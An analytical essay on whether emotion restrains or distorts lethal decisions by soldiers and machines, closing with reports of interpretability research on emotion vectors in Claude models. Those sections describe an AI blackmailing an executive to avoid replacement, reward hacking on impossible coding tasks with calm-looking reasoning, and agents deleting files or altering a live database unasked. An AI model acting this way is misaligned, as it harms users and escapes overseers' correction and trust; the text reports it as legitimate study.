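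Heller replies that sparing enemies puts other people at risk. He retells a story from Anzio, Italy, during the Second World War, when British soldiers noticed a German soldier enjoying the spring weather in full view of them. They decided to frighten him away instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed because the German could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. The German might also have gone on to kill someone. Nobody knows whether sparing him saved lives on balance, though the story is often told in praise of mercy.

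Distance may well weaken compassion too. A bomber crew at 25,000 feet cannot see the faces of the people below, and Heller says that a drone operator may see only smudges on a screen. But Renic and Schwarz note that many accounts of drone warfare describe intimacy and psychological strain, so compassion evidently doesn't require the killer and the victim to be in the same place.

Heller seems too pessimistic about training. He concludes that armies have no evident way to reduce the biases that distort soldiers' decisions, and he cites American and Canadian military reviews that found little that works. But those reviews are about errors of reasoning. Reported misconduct fell after ethics training in the brigade that Warner and colleagues studied, so soldiers' conduct may be easier to improve than their statistical reasoning.

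### The soldiers who supposedly did not fire

If people have a strong inborn resistance to killing, there should be signs of it in battle. The most famous evidence comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a journalist who worked as a US Army historian in the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), he claimed that only 15 to 20% of American riflemen fired their weapons in combat, or 25% at most. He attributed this to an inner resistance so strong that a healthy man "will not of his own volition take life" if he can avoid it.

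Marshall considered riflemen's reluctance to shoot a defect. Riflemen who don't shoot lose battles and get their friends killed, so he wanted the Army to train the reluctance out of them. Opponents of autonomous weapons see it as restraint. Human Rights Watch quotes a retired Army Ranger on the "intense resistance to killing" in most men, a phrase from Dave Grossman's book *On Killing*. Engen (2011), in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, identifies Marshall's numbers as the empirical evidence for Grossman's school of thought. Both readings can be true, since a man who cannot bring himself to shoot a civilian may also be unable to shoot the enemy who is about to kill his friend.

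But Marshall may have made the numbers up. According to History News Network, the Army historian Roger Spiller went through Marshall's records and concluded that his systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention." Marshall claimed at some times to have questioned about 400 companies and at others more than 600, but he did not have time to question that many. John Westover, the aide who travelled with him in Europe, told Spiller that he did not remember Marshall asking soldiers whether they had fired.

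One of Marshall's defenders, a wartime colleague, wrote to American Heritage that the two of them had certainly discussed how many men fired, and that many American soldiers were not aggressive. But the colleague attributed the statistics to Marshall alone.

*S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire* (Chambers, 2003) draws on an interview with Frank Brennan, who as a young officer escorted Marshall to front-line bunkers in Korea in 1953. Brennan admired the way Marshall got groups of tired men to reconstruct a battle, but he recalled that Marshall took few notes and that the question of who had fired came up only in passing. Chambers concludes that Marshall's famous figure for how many soldiers fired was probably a guess. Brennan met Marshall years after *Men Against Fire* came out, so his memories are only indirect evidence about the interviews behind it.

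Even if the figure was right, nearly all the riflemen may have been able to shoot. Engen points out that Marshall usually spoke to each company about a single action, so he could not know whether the same men held back every time. If every rifleman had a 20% chance of firing in each battle, independent of what he did in other battles, about 89% would have fired at least once after ten battles (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

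Soldiers may also hold their fire for many reasons unrelated to conscience, such as being terrified, seeing no target, or not wanting to reveal where they are. Canadian soldiers in the same war trained to hold their fire, and Engen found that their officers' reports complained about too much shooting and never about too little. Marshall himself watched nervous American troops fire at almost anything on Makin Island in 1943, and chose not to report it because he had already decided that the real problem was too little firing.

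Heller also relies on a doubtful number. He writes that nearly 90% of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it. His source, a chapter on military robots, reports only that 90% of soldiers in Vietnam shot at the enemy, and soldiers can shoot while deliberately aiming too high to hit anyone.

None of this shows that people kill easily. Engen (2012), in *Killing for their Country*, finds little support for an innate, biological resistance to killing, but he does not claim that everyone can or will kill. The argument that emotion restrains people from killing needs better evidence than Marshall's.

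### Unease as a warning

Experiments can test the claim about warning much more thoroughly. The best known is the Iowa Gambling Task, which Bechara, Damasio and colleagues used in *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997). Players start with $2,000 in play money and turn over cards from four decks. Every card wins them money, but some also carry a penalty.

| | Win per card | Penalties per ten cards | Result per ten cards |
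|---|---|---|---|
| Two bad decks | $100 | $1,250 | Lose $250 |
| Two good decks | $50 | $250 | Gain $250 |

The bad decks look better at first because the penalties take a while to appear. In one, a single penalty of $1,250 wipes out the gains from ten cards.

Ten healthy people and six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex each turned over 100 cards. This area behind the forehead is involved in emotion. The researchers measured how much the players sweated before each choice, and repeatedly stopped the game to ask them what they thought was going on. The healthy players began to sweat more before reaching for a bad deck while they still said they didn't know which decks were bad. They also began to avoid those decks. By about the fiftieth card they had a hunch, and by about the eightieth, seven of the ten could explain the game.

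The patients never began to sweat before choosing from a bad deck, and they kept choosing badly. Three of them continued even after working out which decks were bad. Shiv and colleagues' patients with similar damage did well at a coin-toss game because the bold choice was always right. The same indifference to losses lost patients money in the Iowa Gambling Task, where the bold choice is a losing one.

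Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, doubted that the healthy players had known as little as they seemed to. "Tell me all you know about what is going on" is a vague question, and a cautious player may not mention a suspicion. Maia and McClelland ran the game with 20 people and asked precise questions, such as how good each deck was on a numerical scale and what it would pay on average. Players who were choosing well nearly always knew which decks were better, and often knew this before their choices reflected it.

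This removes most of the support for the idea that the body reacts to the bad decks before the person knows they are bad. Feeling may still play a part, since Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating, and a feeling can help a person act on something he already knows. The three patients who understood the game and still lost are evidence for that, but they may simply have been slow to change their minds after starting out liking the bad decks. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses in the bad decks came early, patients with the same kind of damage played about as well as healthy people.

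A simple program could also beat the game by keeping a running average for each deck. It would make the same early mistake as the players, because the averages for the bad decks look good until the first big penalties arrive. So emotion is at most one way of producing the warning.

Kandasamy and colleagues looked for bodily warnings outside the laboratory in *Interoceptive Ability Predicts Survival on a London Trading Floor* (2016). They asked 18 male traders at a hedge fund to count their own heartbeats without feeling for a pulse. A trader who counted 30 of 40 beats would score 75 out of 100. The traders averaged about 78, against 67 for a comparison group. Traders with higher scores made more money and tended to have lasted longer in the job.

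This need not contradict the finding by Lo and colleagues that traders with stronger emotional reactions did worse, because noticing a racing heart is different from having one more often. A trader who notices early that he is uneasy might cut a bad position or realise that he is in no state to trade.

Still, the study covered only 18 men on one trading floor, and the researchers did not follow novices over the years to see who survived. Long experience might sharpen the ability to sense heartbeats, or both might depend on something else. The counting test is also flawed, because someone who knows that his heart beats roughly once a second can score well by counting seconds. Desmedt, Luminet and Corneille (2018) found that scores dropped sharply when they told people to report only the beats they actually felt, so good traders may just be good at estimating.

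Even a real bodily signal may not tell a person what to do. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. He could hear the unease in his squad leaders' voices. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The unease was a reasonable response to the danger, but it did not indicate where the enemy was, and it could have made firing seem more urgent.

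Ramos nevertheless wants people to keep the decision to kill in close combat, because he thinks they understand context and intention in a way that computers cannot. He would have welcomed software that pointed out contradictions in what his men were telling him. His argument is for human judgment, which is different from unease. A soldier's bad feeling about a car, like those in Gregory's checkpoint reports, is useful only if soldiers have it more often about bombers than about doctors driving home.

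### Refusing to take part

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. The Army later put the number at 347, and the memorial there lists 504 names. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air. He landed between a group of villagers in a bunker and the soldiers advancing on them. He told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they started shooting, and called in other helicopters to fly the villagers out. By most accounts he was furious when he reported the killing to his superiors, and an order to stop followed.

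Thompson obstructed his own side rather than refusing an order, since nobody had ordered him to shoot the villagers. Obedient machines would be even less likely to obstruct their own side than to refuse an order. Anger seems to have helped Thompson act, although Arkin lists it among the emotions that designers could usefully leave out.

Soldiers on the ground refused as well. James Dursi testified at the court martial of William Calley, the lieutenant who directed much of the killing, that he had stood at a ditch full of villagers while another soldier, Paul Meadlo, fired into it. Meadlo was crying and shouting at him to shoot, but Dursi would not. Both men were plainly in distress, so emotion alone does not explain why only Dursi refused.

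Refusal can also bring down a government. In February 1917, crowds filled the streets of Petrograd, the Russian capital, and the tsar told the army to restore order. On the 26th, by the old Russian calendar, soldiers from a training detachment of the Volynsky Regiment fired on demonstrators and killed dozens. The next morning the same soldiers refused to go out again, and one of their officers was shot dead. They went to neighbouring regiments to urge them to join, and by evening tens of thousands of soldiers had done so. Three days later the tsar abdicated.

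The soldiers probably had several motives, and compassion may have been only one of them. Many were recent conscripts with a lot in common with the people they were shooting, but they were also tired of the war and afraid of being sent to the front. Whatever their motives, the tsar needed thousands of men to cooperate, and each man who refused made it easier for the next to refuse.

Obedient machines would remove this check. Human Rights Watch warned in 2012 that emotionless robots could serve dictators who no longer had to fear that their troops would turn on them. A ruler with a robot police force would still need people to program, repair and switch on the machines, but he would need far fewer people, they would work far from the crowd, and he could choose them for their loyalty. Peter Asaro, a philosopher whom Human Rights Watch quotes, adds that the threat alone might keep people from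 protesting, because they would know that the machines will fire.

Heller's first answer is that designers could program a weapon never to attack anyone it identifies as a civilian, whatever its commander orders. Arkin's design requires permission from two people, each with a key, to change the permanent rules. Such a lock would be useful against an angry captain and might have stopped Calley, but it would not restrain a government that writes the rules and holds both keys.

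His second answer is that human refusal is a poor safeguard, because soldiers can also carry out illegal orders and appear to do so much more often than they disobey. He cites a study in which 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 26 of 40 men followed an experimenter's instructions to give a stranger what they apparently believed were shocks of up to 450 volts, and many of them trembled and sweated as they did so.

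Milgram's results also partly support the other side. Fourteen of the 40 men stopped before the maximum shock. In a later version, two actors posing as fellow participants refused to continue, and only four of 40 real participants then gave the maximum shock. This is somewhat similar to what happened among the regiments in Petrograd. Some of Milgram's participants said they had suspected the shocks were fake, so the exact percentages may not be reliable.

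Heller's comparison of obedience with refusal has a gap as well. A ruler who expects his troops to refuse may never order a massacre, and there is no record of the deaths this prevents. But a ruler can often replace someone who refuses. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, the troops went in, and soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. Refusal is an unreliable check on rulers, and it works best when many people refuse at once.

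### What stopped Stanislav Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket flames.

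Petrov gave reasons for his decision, though people often tell this as a story about instinct, and he encouraged them. "I had a funny feeling in my gut," he told David Hoffman of the *Washington Post* in 1999, but he also said in that interview that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. In other accounts he added that the system was new and he did not trust it, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

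His training mattered too. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses and only occasionally took a shift in the commander's chair. He told the BBC in 2013 that his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to give and obey orders, and he thought any of them would have reported an attack. He also said he had never been certain, and put the odds at about fifty-fifty.

Petrov's argument about the number of missiles does not depend on feeling anything. Suppose that an alarm is equally likely to mean a real attack or a fault, that a real attack would begin with as few as five missiles one time in 100, and that a fault would show so few nine times in ten. The odds are then 90 to one that the alarm is a fault (0.9 divided by 0.01). A program with those assumptions would have reached the same conclusion as Petrov. The system in the bunker had no such check, and it rated its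 own warning as highly reliable.

Unease may have made Petrov look for a reason to doubt the alarm, or he may have seen the reason first and felt uneasy because of it. These interviews cannot show which came first, because he gave them years later, when he already knew he had been right. Fear could just as easily have made him believe the alarm, since he was sitting under a siren and a screen that read "launch". A different report also might not have started a war. Petrov did not control any missiles, and Russian officials have since said that a counterattack would have required confirmation from other sources.

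The case is good evidence that a person who is free to doubt a machine can stop its mistake, but much weaker evidence that the doubt has to be a feeling.

### An objection that no error rate can answer

Human Rights Watch also argues that autonomous weapons would violate human dignity even if they never hit the wrong person, because whoever takes a life should understand what a life is worth. A machine cannot understand this because it has never lost anyone and will never die. Renic and Schwarz likewise locate the wrong in how the weapon selects a person, since its missile does the same thing to a body as one that a human operator fires.

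Evidence about how often robots make mistakes can neither refute nor support this objection. Only a moral argument can answer it. Heller argues that the robot does not really decide to kill anyone, because the people who programmed its targeting rules have already decided. Renic and Schwarz find this argument incomplete, since programmers who train a system on data don't choose each target and may not foresee whom it will select.

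If Arkin turned out to be right, defenders of the dignity objection would also have to accept more wrongful shootings. If soldiers wrongly fired on ten cars in every 10,000 and robots on six, keeping the robots away from the checkpoint would mean that the people in four more cars came under fire. Human Rights Watch does not expect to face that choice, because it considers a weapon that makes no errors extremely unlikely. But the choice would arise as soon as robots made somewhat fewer errors than soldiers.

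## The case that failures move instead of disappearing

Arkin and most of his critics compare a robot with the soldier it would replace. Researchers who study accidents also look at the people who remain: the engineers who wrote the robot's software, the supervisor who watches it, and the commander who sends out hundreds of copies at once. They argue that automation removes some of the operator's mistakes but makes other mistakes possible.

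Even if failures move, their total can change. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, accepts that autopilots have made flying safer and thinks autonomous systems may well outperform people in normal conditions. He worries about abnormal conditions, in which a machine follows its programmers' instructions exactly and they turn out to be wrong.

### Mistakes made years earlier

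Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic statement of this position in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote that designers of industrial plants and aircraft cockpits often regarded human operators as unreliable and tried to eliminate them. But designers make mistakes too, she pointed out, and these can be a major source of trouble once a plant is running. She gave no figures because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish numbers that were so hard to interpret.

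*Machine Failing* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, gives military examples. In one, from the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A timing error in the software made the battery's computer track missiles less precisely the longer it ran, so a calmer crew would have had the same faulty data. Specialists had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

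Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials write down the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and its future users test it near the end, when changing the design costs too much.

He traces part of the *Vincennes* disaster to this method. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, the company that built Aegis, wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Jaffe had served in Vietnam on ships with forerunners of the system, and he recalls screaming at his boss about it. The finished display had no such indicator, so to tell whether an aircraft was climbing, operators had to compare altitudes from different moments and subtract in their heads or on paper during a battle. Fogarty's report mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

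If Ding is right, stress and design probably worked together. Stress makes mental arithmetic harder, and the design required a frightened crew to do it. But the indicator would not have helped if the crew had asked about the wrong track number, and Ding thinks Aegis should also have alerted them when it changed a track number.

For contrast, Ding describes Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit that develops its programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. During the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021, its flight-planning tool began to fail because there were so many flights, and the team made several repairs within 12 hours. He acknowledges that this was a single operation and that a fault in a planning tool is less dangerous than one in a missile battery. His other main cases are all accidents, so they can't show how often software developed with the waterfall method works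 well. They are still good evidence that some failures blamed on operators began years earlier, in offices away from combat.

### The work left for the supervisor

Bainbridge noticed that operators end up with the tasks designers could not work out how to automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

She thought watching was close to impossible. People cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. The owners also usually installed the machine because it decides faster or better than a person, yet they expect a person to judge whether its decisions are right. And automatic control can hide a developing fault. If a cooling pipe has a slow leak, for example, the controller may open a valve slightly further every hour. The temperature stays normal until the valve is fully open, and then it climbs quickly.

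Taking over is no easier. When something has gone wrong, the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but he has had little practice and suddenly has a great deal to do. One of Scharre's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Frozen airspeed sensors made the autopilot disengage, and the pilots then stalled an aircraft that had been flying normally. All 228 people on board died.

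The supervisor of a machine that never panics may therefore have little to do for long periods and then face a serious failure. Bainbridge recommended alarms, simulator practice and, where possible, some regular hands-on control, rather than an end to automation. She also suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need help, may require the most spending on training.

### Calm, consistent and wrong

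Consistency is not the same as accuracy. Suppose that guards have to estimate the speed of approaching cars. Their *bias* is their average error over many estimates. Their *variance* measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. A standard measure of inaccuracy, the mean squared error, combines the two:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a car is going 30 miles an hour. The guards' estimates average 32, with a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 6, so their mean squared error is 2² + 6² = 40. A machine that reads 37 every time has no variance, but its mean squared error is 7² = 49, so it is less accurate than the guards. If it read 33 every time, its mean squared error would be 3² = 9.

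Calm consistency reduces the variance but not the bias. That can still be a large gain. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who called this kind of variance "noise", thought organisations badly underestimated it. In Nesterak's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, he discusses an insurance company whose executives expected their underwriters' judgments of the same case to vary by about 10%, when they actually varied by about 55%. Kahneman says a rule or a checklist can remove nearly all the noise from simple judgments.

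A consistent error is also easier to predict. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein imagine a team at a shooting range whose shots all land in the same place, away from the bull's-eye. Anyone who looks at the target can guess where the next shot will go, and the team could adjust its sights. A manufacturer could similarly correct every copy of a program with one update, but only if someone notices the error first and, as Dhahran showed, the update arrives in time.

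Removing fear could reduce bias as well as variance, since anxiety pushed the police officers in the plastic-bullet experiment in one direction, towards shooting.

Some machines are inconsistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave language models from 2025 the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and measured how much of their error came from variance. That share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, so their mistakes on long tasks differed more from one attempt to the next. Averaging several answers reduced the variance without changing the bias. Averaging works for exam questions, but not for actions that can't be undone, such as a robot firing a shot.

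The tasks in that study had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that if developers train a model on a badly chosen objective, specification error would eventually dominate, because greater capability would reduce the other kinds of error but not that one.

### A thousand decisions a day

Mean squared error describes how far off a single decision is likely to be, but Scharre is more concerned with how many decisions go wrong at the same time. He writes that "humans tend to be idiosyncratic", so people in the same situation often reach different conclusions, while identical machines probably share the same flaw. He gives the example of the first deployment of F-22 fighters to the Pacific, when eight of them suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the International Date Line. He argues that a fleet of autonomous weapons that failed together could be catastrophic, even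 if each weapon made fewer mistakes than a person.

A made-up example shows when he would be right. Suppose people at a set of checkpoints make 1,000 decisions a day, and each decision has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. They would make 20 errors a day on average, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so even a day with 40 errors would be extremely rare.

If 1,000 identical machines each make one decision a day and are wrong only 1% of the time, but always together, their errors average 10 a day. They make none on about 99 days out of 100 and 1,000 on the other day. A buyer who tried them for 30 days would have about a 74% chance of seeing no errors.

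Most real systems fall somewhere between these extremes. The variance of the number of errors in a day is

n·p(1−p)·[1 + (n−1)ρ]

where *n* is the number of decisions, *p* is the chance that each one is wrong, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between the errors in any two decisions. If ρ is 0, an error in one decision says nothing about the others. If it is 1, all the decisions are right or wrong together. The part before the brackets is the variance for independent errors. The brackets add the effect of shared errors, and because each decision can go wrong along with 999 others, even a tiny correlation matters. A ρ of 0.01 makes the variance about 11 times as large.

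If harm is proportional to the number of errors, the machines do half as much harm as the people at any value of ρ.

Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of the day's errors, so that ten errors in one day do 100 times as much harm as one. The average of a squared number equals its variance plus the square of its mean, which gives these averages:

- People: 19.6 + 20² = 419.6
- Machines: 9.9 × (1 + 999ρ) + 10², or roughly 110 + 9,890ρ

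The two averages are equal when ρ is about 0.03. Above that, the machines do more harm, although they make half as many errors. If they always fail together, their average is 10,000, about 24 times the average for people.

It is reasonable to assume that harm is proportional to the number of errors when each error hurts one person and has no further consequences. A thousand wrongful shootings in a day kill as many people as a thousand spread over a year. But harm can grow faster than the number of errors if hospitals run out of beds, or if the other side mistakes the shootings for an offensive and retaliates. Financial regulators face a similar problem. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* examines how diversifying lowers a bank's own risk of failure, and why the mix of assets that suits each bank may not suit the system if the priority is to avoid many banks failing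 at once.

Harm could also grow more slowly than the number of errors. A day with 1,000 wrongful shootings would probably force someone to fix the software, whereas people who make 20 errors a day might carry on for years. Squaring the errors conveniently gives extra weight to disasters, but nobody has shown that it matches the harm at a real checkpoint.

### People also fail together

Scharre is surely right that thousands of soldiers are extremely unlikely to make exactly the same mistake in the same way. But the threshold of 0.03 depends on human errors being completely independent, and they aren't, because soldiers follow the same orders, pass on rumours such as the F-14 report on the *Vincennes*, and catch one another's panic.

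The same formula applies to people. If people's errors are correlated, the machines' errors can be more correlated before the machines do more harm than people, still assuming that harm grows with the square of the errors.

| Correlation between people's errors | Standard deviation of people's daily errors | Machines do more harm if their own correlation exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.4 | 0.03 |
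| 0.01 | 14.7 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 31.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.10 | 44.5 | 0.23 |

Once the correlation between people's errors reaches about 0.49, the machines do less harm even if they always fail together. So showing that copies of a program share their mistakes isn't enough to show that they do more harm than people. Replacing frightened soldiers with identical robots would remove the correlation caused by shared fear but add correlation caused by shared software, and which is larger depends on the soldiers and the software.

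Organisations also choose how alike their people are. Mandatory sentencing guidelines made American judges' sentences more uniform, but according to Kahneman, the differences between judges returned to roughly their old level after the guidelines became advisory in 2005. He considered this a loss because people who commit the same crime should get similar sentences. Scharre values such variety because it helps prevent everyone from failing at once. Both have a point, since a good rule can improve most decisions but lead everyone to make the same mistake in cases its writers didn't foresee.

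### Measuring a real system

To use the formula, researchers would need error rates for people and machines on the same cases, and a reliable way to establish the right answer afterwards. They would also need to count the errors each day for long enough to see how much the number varies. If the daily error count for the people in the example had a standard deviation of 10 instead of 4.4, the correlation between their errors would be about 0.004. The counts for people and machines have to cover the same days, because a day of unusually difficult cases will make errors cluster whoever is deciding.

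Rare failures are much harder to measure, and the same correlation can describe very different risks. Machines that make 1,000 decisions a day with an error rate of 1% and a ρ of 0.03 might make about 62 errors on one day in ten and about four on each of the others. Or they might make about ten errors on almost every day and get all 1,000 decisions wrong once in nine years. The average and the variance are the same in both cases. In the second case, a year of testing would miss the day of total failure about 90% of the time, and the testers would conclude that ρ was close to zero.

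Expert judgment may not fill the gap. Scharre cites the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that NASA estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle ranged from about one in 100, among working engineers, to one in 100,000, among managers. Small probabilities also mislead people who forget how often a system will face the risk. A system with a one-in-10,000 chance of firing on a friendly aircraft in each encounter would do so about 100 times in a million encounters.

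The harm also depends on how quickly someone stops a failing system. Suppose the 1,000 machines that always fail together make their decisions evenly over ten hours, and a supervisor switches them off after the first hour of the bad day. They then make 100 errors that day instead of 1,000. With squared harm, their average harm falls from 10,000 to 100, well below the roughly 420 for independent people. This leaves aside any harm from having no machines for the other nine hours. A fleet's risk therefore depends partly on whether its supervisor notices the failure and can still switch the machines off.

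In war, even good measurements of failure rates may go out of date quickly. An enemy who learns what makes the machines fail will try to create those conditions as often as possible, so a failure that occurred on one day in 100 during testing could occur every day in battle until someone corrects the software.

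## Do AI agents respond to pressure as if they had emotions?

Arkin's argument and most replies to it assume that the machine stays calm. This is reasonable for the software in a missile battery, where a programmer would have to add anything resembling panic on purpose, but less reasonable for language models, whose behaviour nobody writes line by line. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it by people, and then trains it to act as a helpful assistant. Desperate people in that text make different choices from calm ones, so a model that predicts them well probably has to represent desperation in some form. The same representation could influence what the assistant does when it gets into difficulty itself.

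### How researchers look for an emotion in a model

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, where they work. A language model processes text as long lists of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers wanted to find a direction in these numbers, called a *vector*, for each of 171 emotion words. For "desperate", they did the following:

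1. They had the model write short stories about a desperate character, 12 on each of 100 topics.
2. They ran the stories back through the model, recorded its internal activity and averaged it over all the stories.
3. They subtracted the average for all 171 emotions, which left what was distinctive about desperation.
4. They removed the main patterns of activity that also appear in emotionally neutral text.

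A vector found this way works as a gauge, because researchers can measure how far the model's activity points in its direction. They can also *steer* the model by adding some of the vector while it works:

new activity = original activity + strength × vector

A positive strength pushes the model towards "desperate" and a negative one pushes it away.

The team first checked that the vectors measured more than emotional vocabulary. In one message, a cheerful user says they have taken Tylenol, feel great and want help getting more. When the researchers changed only the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user sounded just as happy.

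They also asked the model to choose between pairs of activities drawn from a list of 64, and rated each activity the way chess players are rated, based on how often the model chose it. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its rating by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a 212-point lead means winning about 77% of the time.

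The vectors follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text. When the model writes a story, for example, they follow the characters' emotions. A soldier may stay angry for months about one patrol, but the researchers found no similarly persistent activity in the model. It can still use earlier parts of the same conversation, though, so a long run of failures can affect what it does next.

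### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a test in which the model handles email for a fictional company under the name Alex. The model reads that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Across a set of similar scenarios, an early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. The "desperate" vector became active when the model read the executive's pleading emails, as it might for any character. Its activation rose again when the model considered its own position, with seven minutes left, and chose blackmail.

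Goldenberg (2026) reports in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate to 72%, while steering it the other way reduced the rate to zero.

The fall to zero is more informative than the rise. Adding a large amount of "desperate" shows what the model could do in an artificial state that it may never reach by itself. Removing desperation and adding calm eliminated blackmail that the model committed without interference, so the original 22% probably depended on something these vectors capture. But "calm" may also have made the model more passive in general, in which case it might have stopped useful actions too. The finding applies to a version that Anthropic never released, and the company says the released model rarely blackmails anyone in this test.

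Other emotions had less straightforward effects. Adding a moderate amount of "angry" increased blackmail, but with a large amount the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, apparently because nervousness had been restraining the model, much as defenders of emotion say unease restrains people.

The researchers found a similar pattern in programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" vector was low on the first attempt and rose after each failure. It peaked when the model came up with a trick that exploited a feature of the test data, and subsided once the trick had passed the tests. Programmers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, and training can encourage it. Steering the model towards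 "desperate" raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%, while steering it towards "calm" reduced the rate.

When researchers reduced the "calm" vector, the model's writing included outbursts in capital letters and open questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. When they increased the "desperate" vector, the model cheated just as much, but in some cases its written reasoning was orderly and showed no distress. In those cases, the assistant would have seemed composed to a supervisor who read only the text, whereas the platoon leader in Afghanistan could hear the unease in his squad leaders' voices.

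Some evidence suggests that this is not unique to Claude. *The Pain Axis* (2026) reports an experiment in which 25 models were steered along a single direction and then completed a sentence about how they felt. As the steering grew stronger, their answers went from calm through lonely and hurting to desperate, and at the highest strength they produced repetition or nonsense. That test measured what the models wrote about themselves, which matters less than whether they blackmail anyone. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) studied performance and safety in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* and found that some emotions improved both. The effects did not simply grow with the strength of the emotion, so more of a helpful emotion was not always better.

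### When calm makes things worse

Anthropic's summary proposes that strengthening "calm" could reduce cheating in code, but results the company published that same month point against making models as calm as possible. Those results appear in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that its developer releases with it.

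Anthropic studied an earlier version of Mythos Preview that sometimes did serious damage while helping programmers. It deleted files without being asked, overwrote a colleague's work, or changed a live database when the user had only asked what was wrong with it. The researchers cut off records of real sessions just before the destructive step and had the model continue each one many times, with and without steering.

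Steering the model toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made it less likely to stop and deliberate and more likely to do something destructive. Steering it toward frustration or paranoia, or toward traits such as "perfectionist", "cautious" and "analytical", had the opposite effect. The same pattern appeared without steering. Positive emotions were more active, and negative ones less active, in the steps before a destructive action than in similar sessions where the model paused to think.

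Anthropic had not expected this. It suggests that negative emotions push the model to stop and think, much as people in a bad mood tend to ruminate and feel less able to act. In terms of Simon's theory, if alarm is what interrupts a job, a very peaceful agent will carry on even when the next step is to delete the wrong folder.

Calm may make an agent less likely to look for a harmful way out, but also less likely to stop and think once it sees one. It could therefore plausibly help in one kind of task and harm in another. The figures below are invented to show how the two effects could combine.

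| | Considers a harmful action | Then goes ahead without stopping to think | Does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible task, agitated agent | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| Impossible task, calm agent | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Ordinary task, agitated agent | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| Ordinary task, calm agent | 30% | 80% | 24% |

In the impossible task, the agent has to search for a way to cheat, and desperation drives that search. A calm agent is much less tempted to cheat, which more than makes up for its having fewer second thoughts. In the ordinary task, the destructive command is the quickest way past an obstacle, so a calm agent considers it just as often but stops itself less often.

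This account fits the finding that less nervousness led to more blackmail, and researchers could test it by measuring whether "calm" also reduced deliberation in the blackmail scenarios. A more mundane explanation is that the experiments used different models, and "calm" is not quite the same as "peaceful". But Mythos Preview resembles the older model in at least one way. In one session, a tool returned no output, and the model's "desperate" activity slowly built up as it tried 847 times to get round the problem. It described one of these attempts as a desperate hack in a code comment. Anthropic also saw these vectors rise before some cases of reward hacking, though it reports no steering experiment on those cases.

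### Emotions or situations?

Hiranya Peiris, an astrophysicist at Cambridge, doubts that the vectors represent emotions. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026), she proposes that the model represents the kind of situation it is in, such as how many options remain, whether anyone is watching, and whether it can undo an action. People describe running out of options in the language of desperation, so a vector built from stories about desperate characters will also capture "running out of options". The model then does what usually follows in such a situation. On this view, steering with "desperate" works because it changes a representation of the situation that happens to overlap with the emotion.

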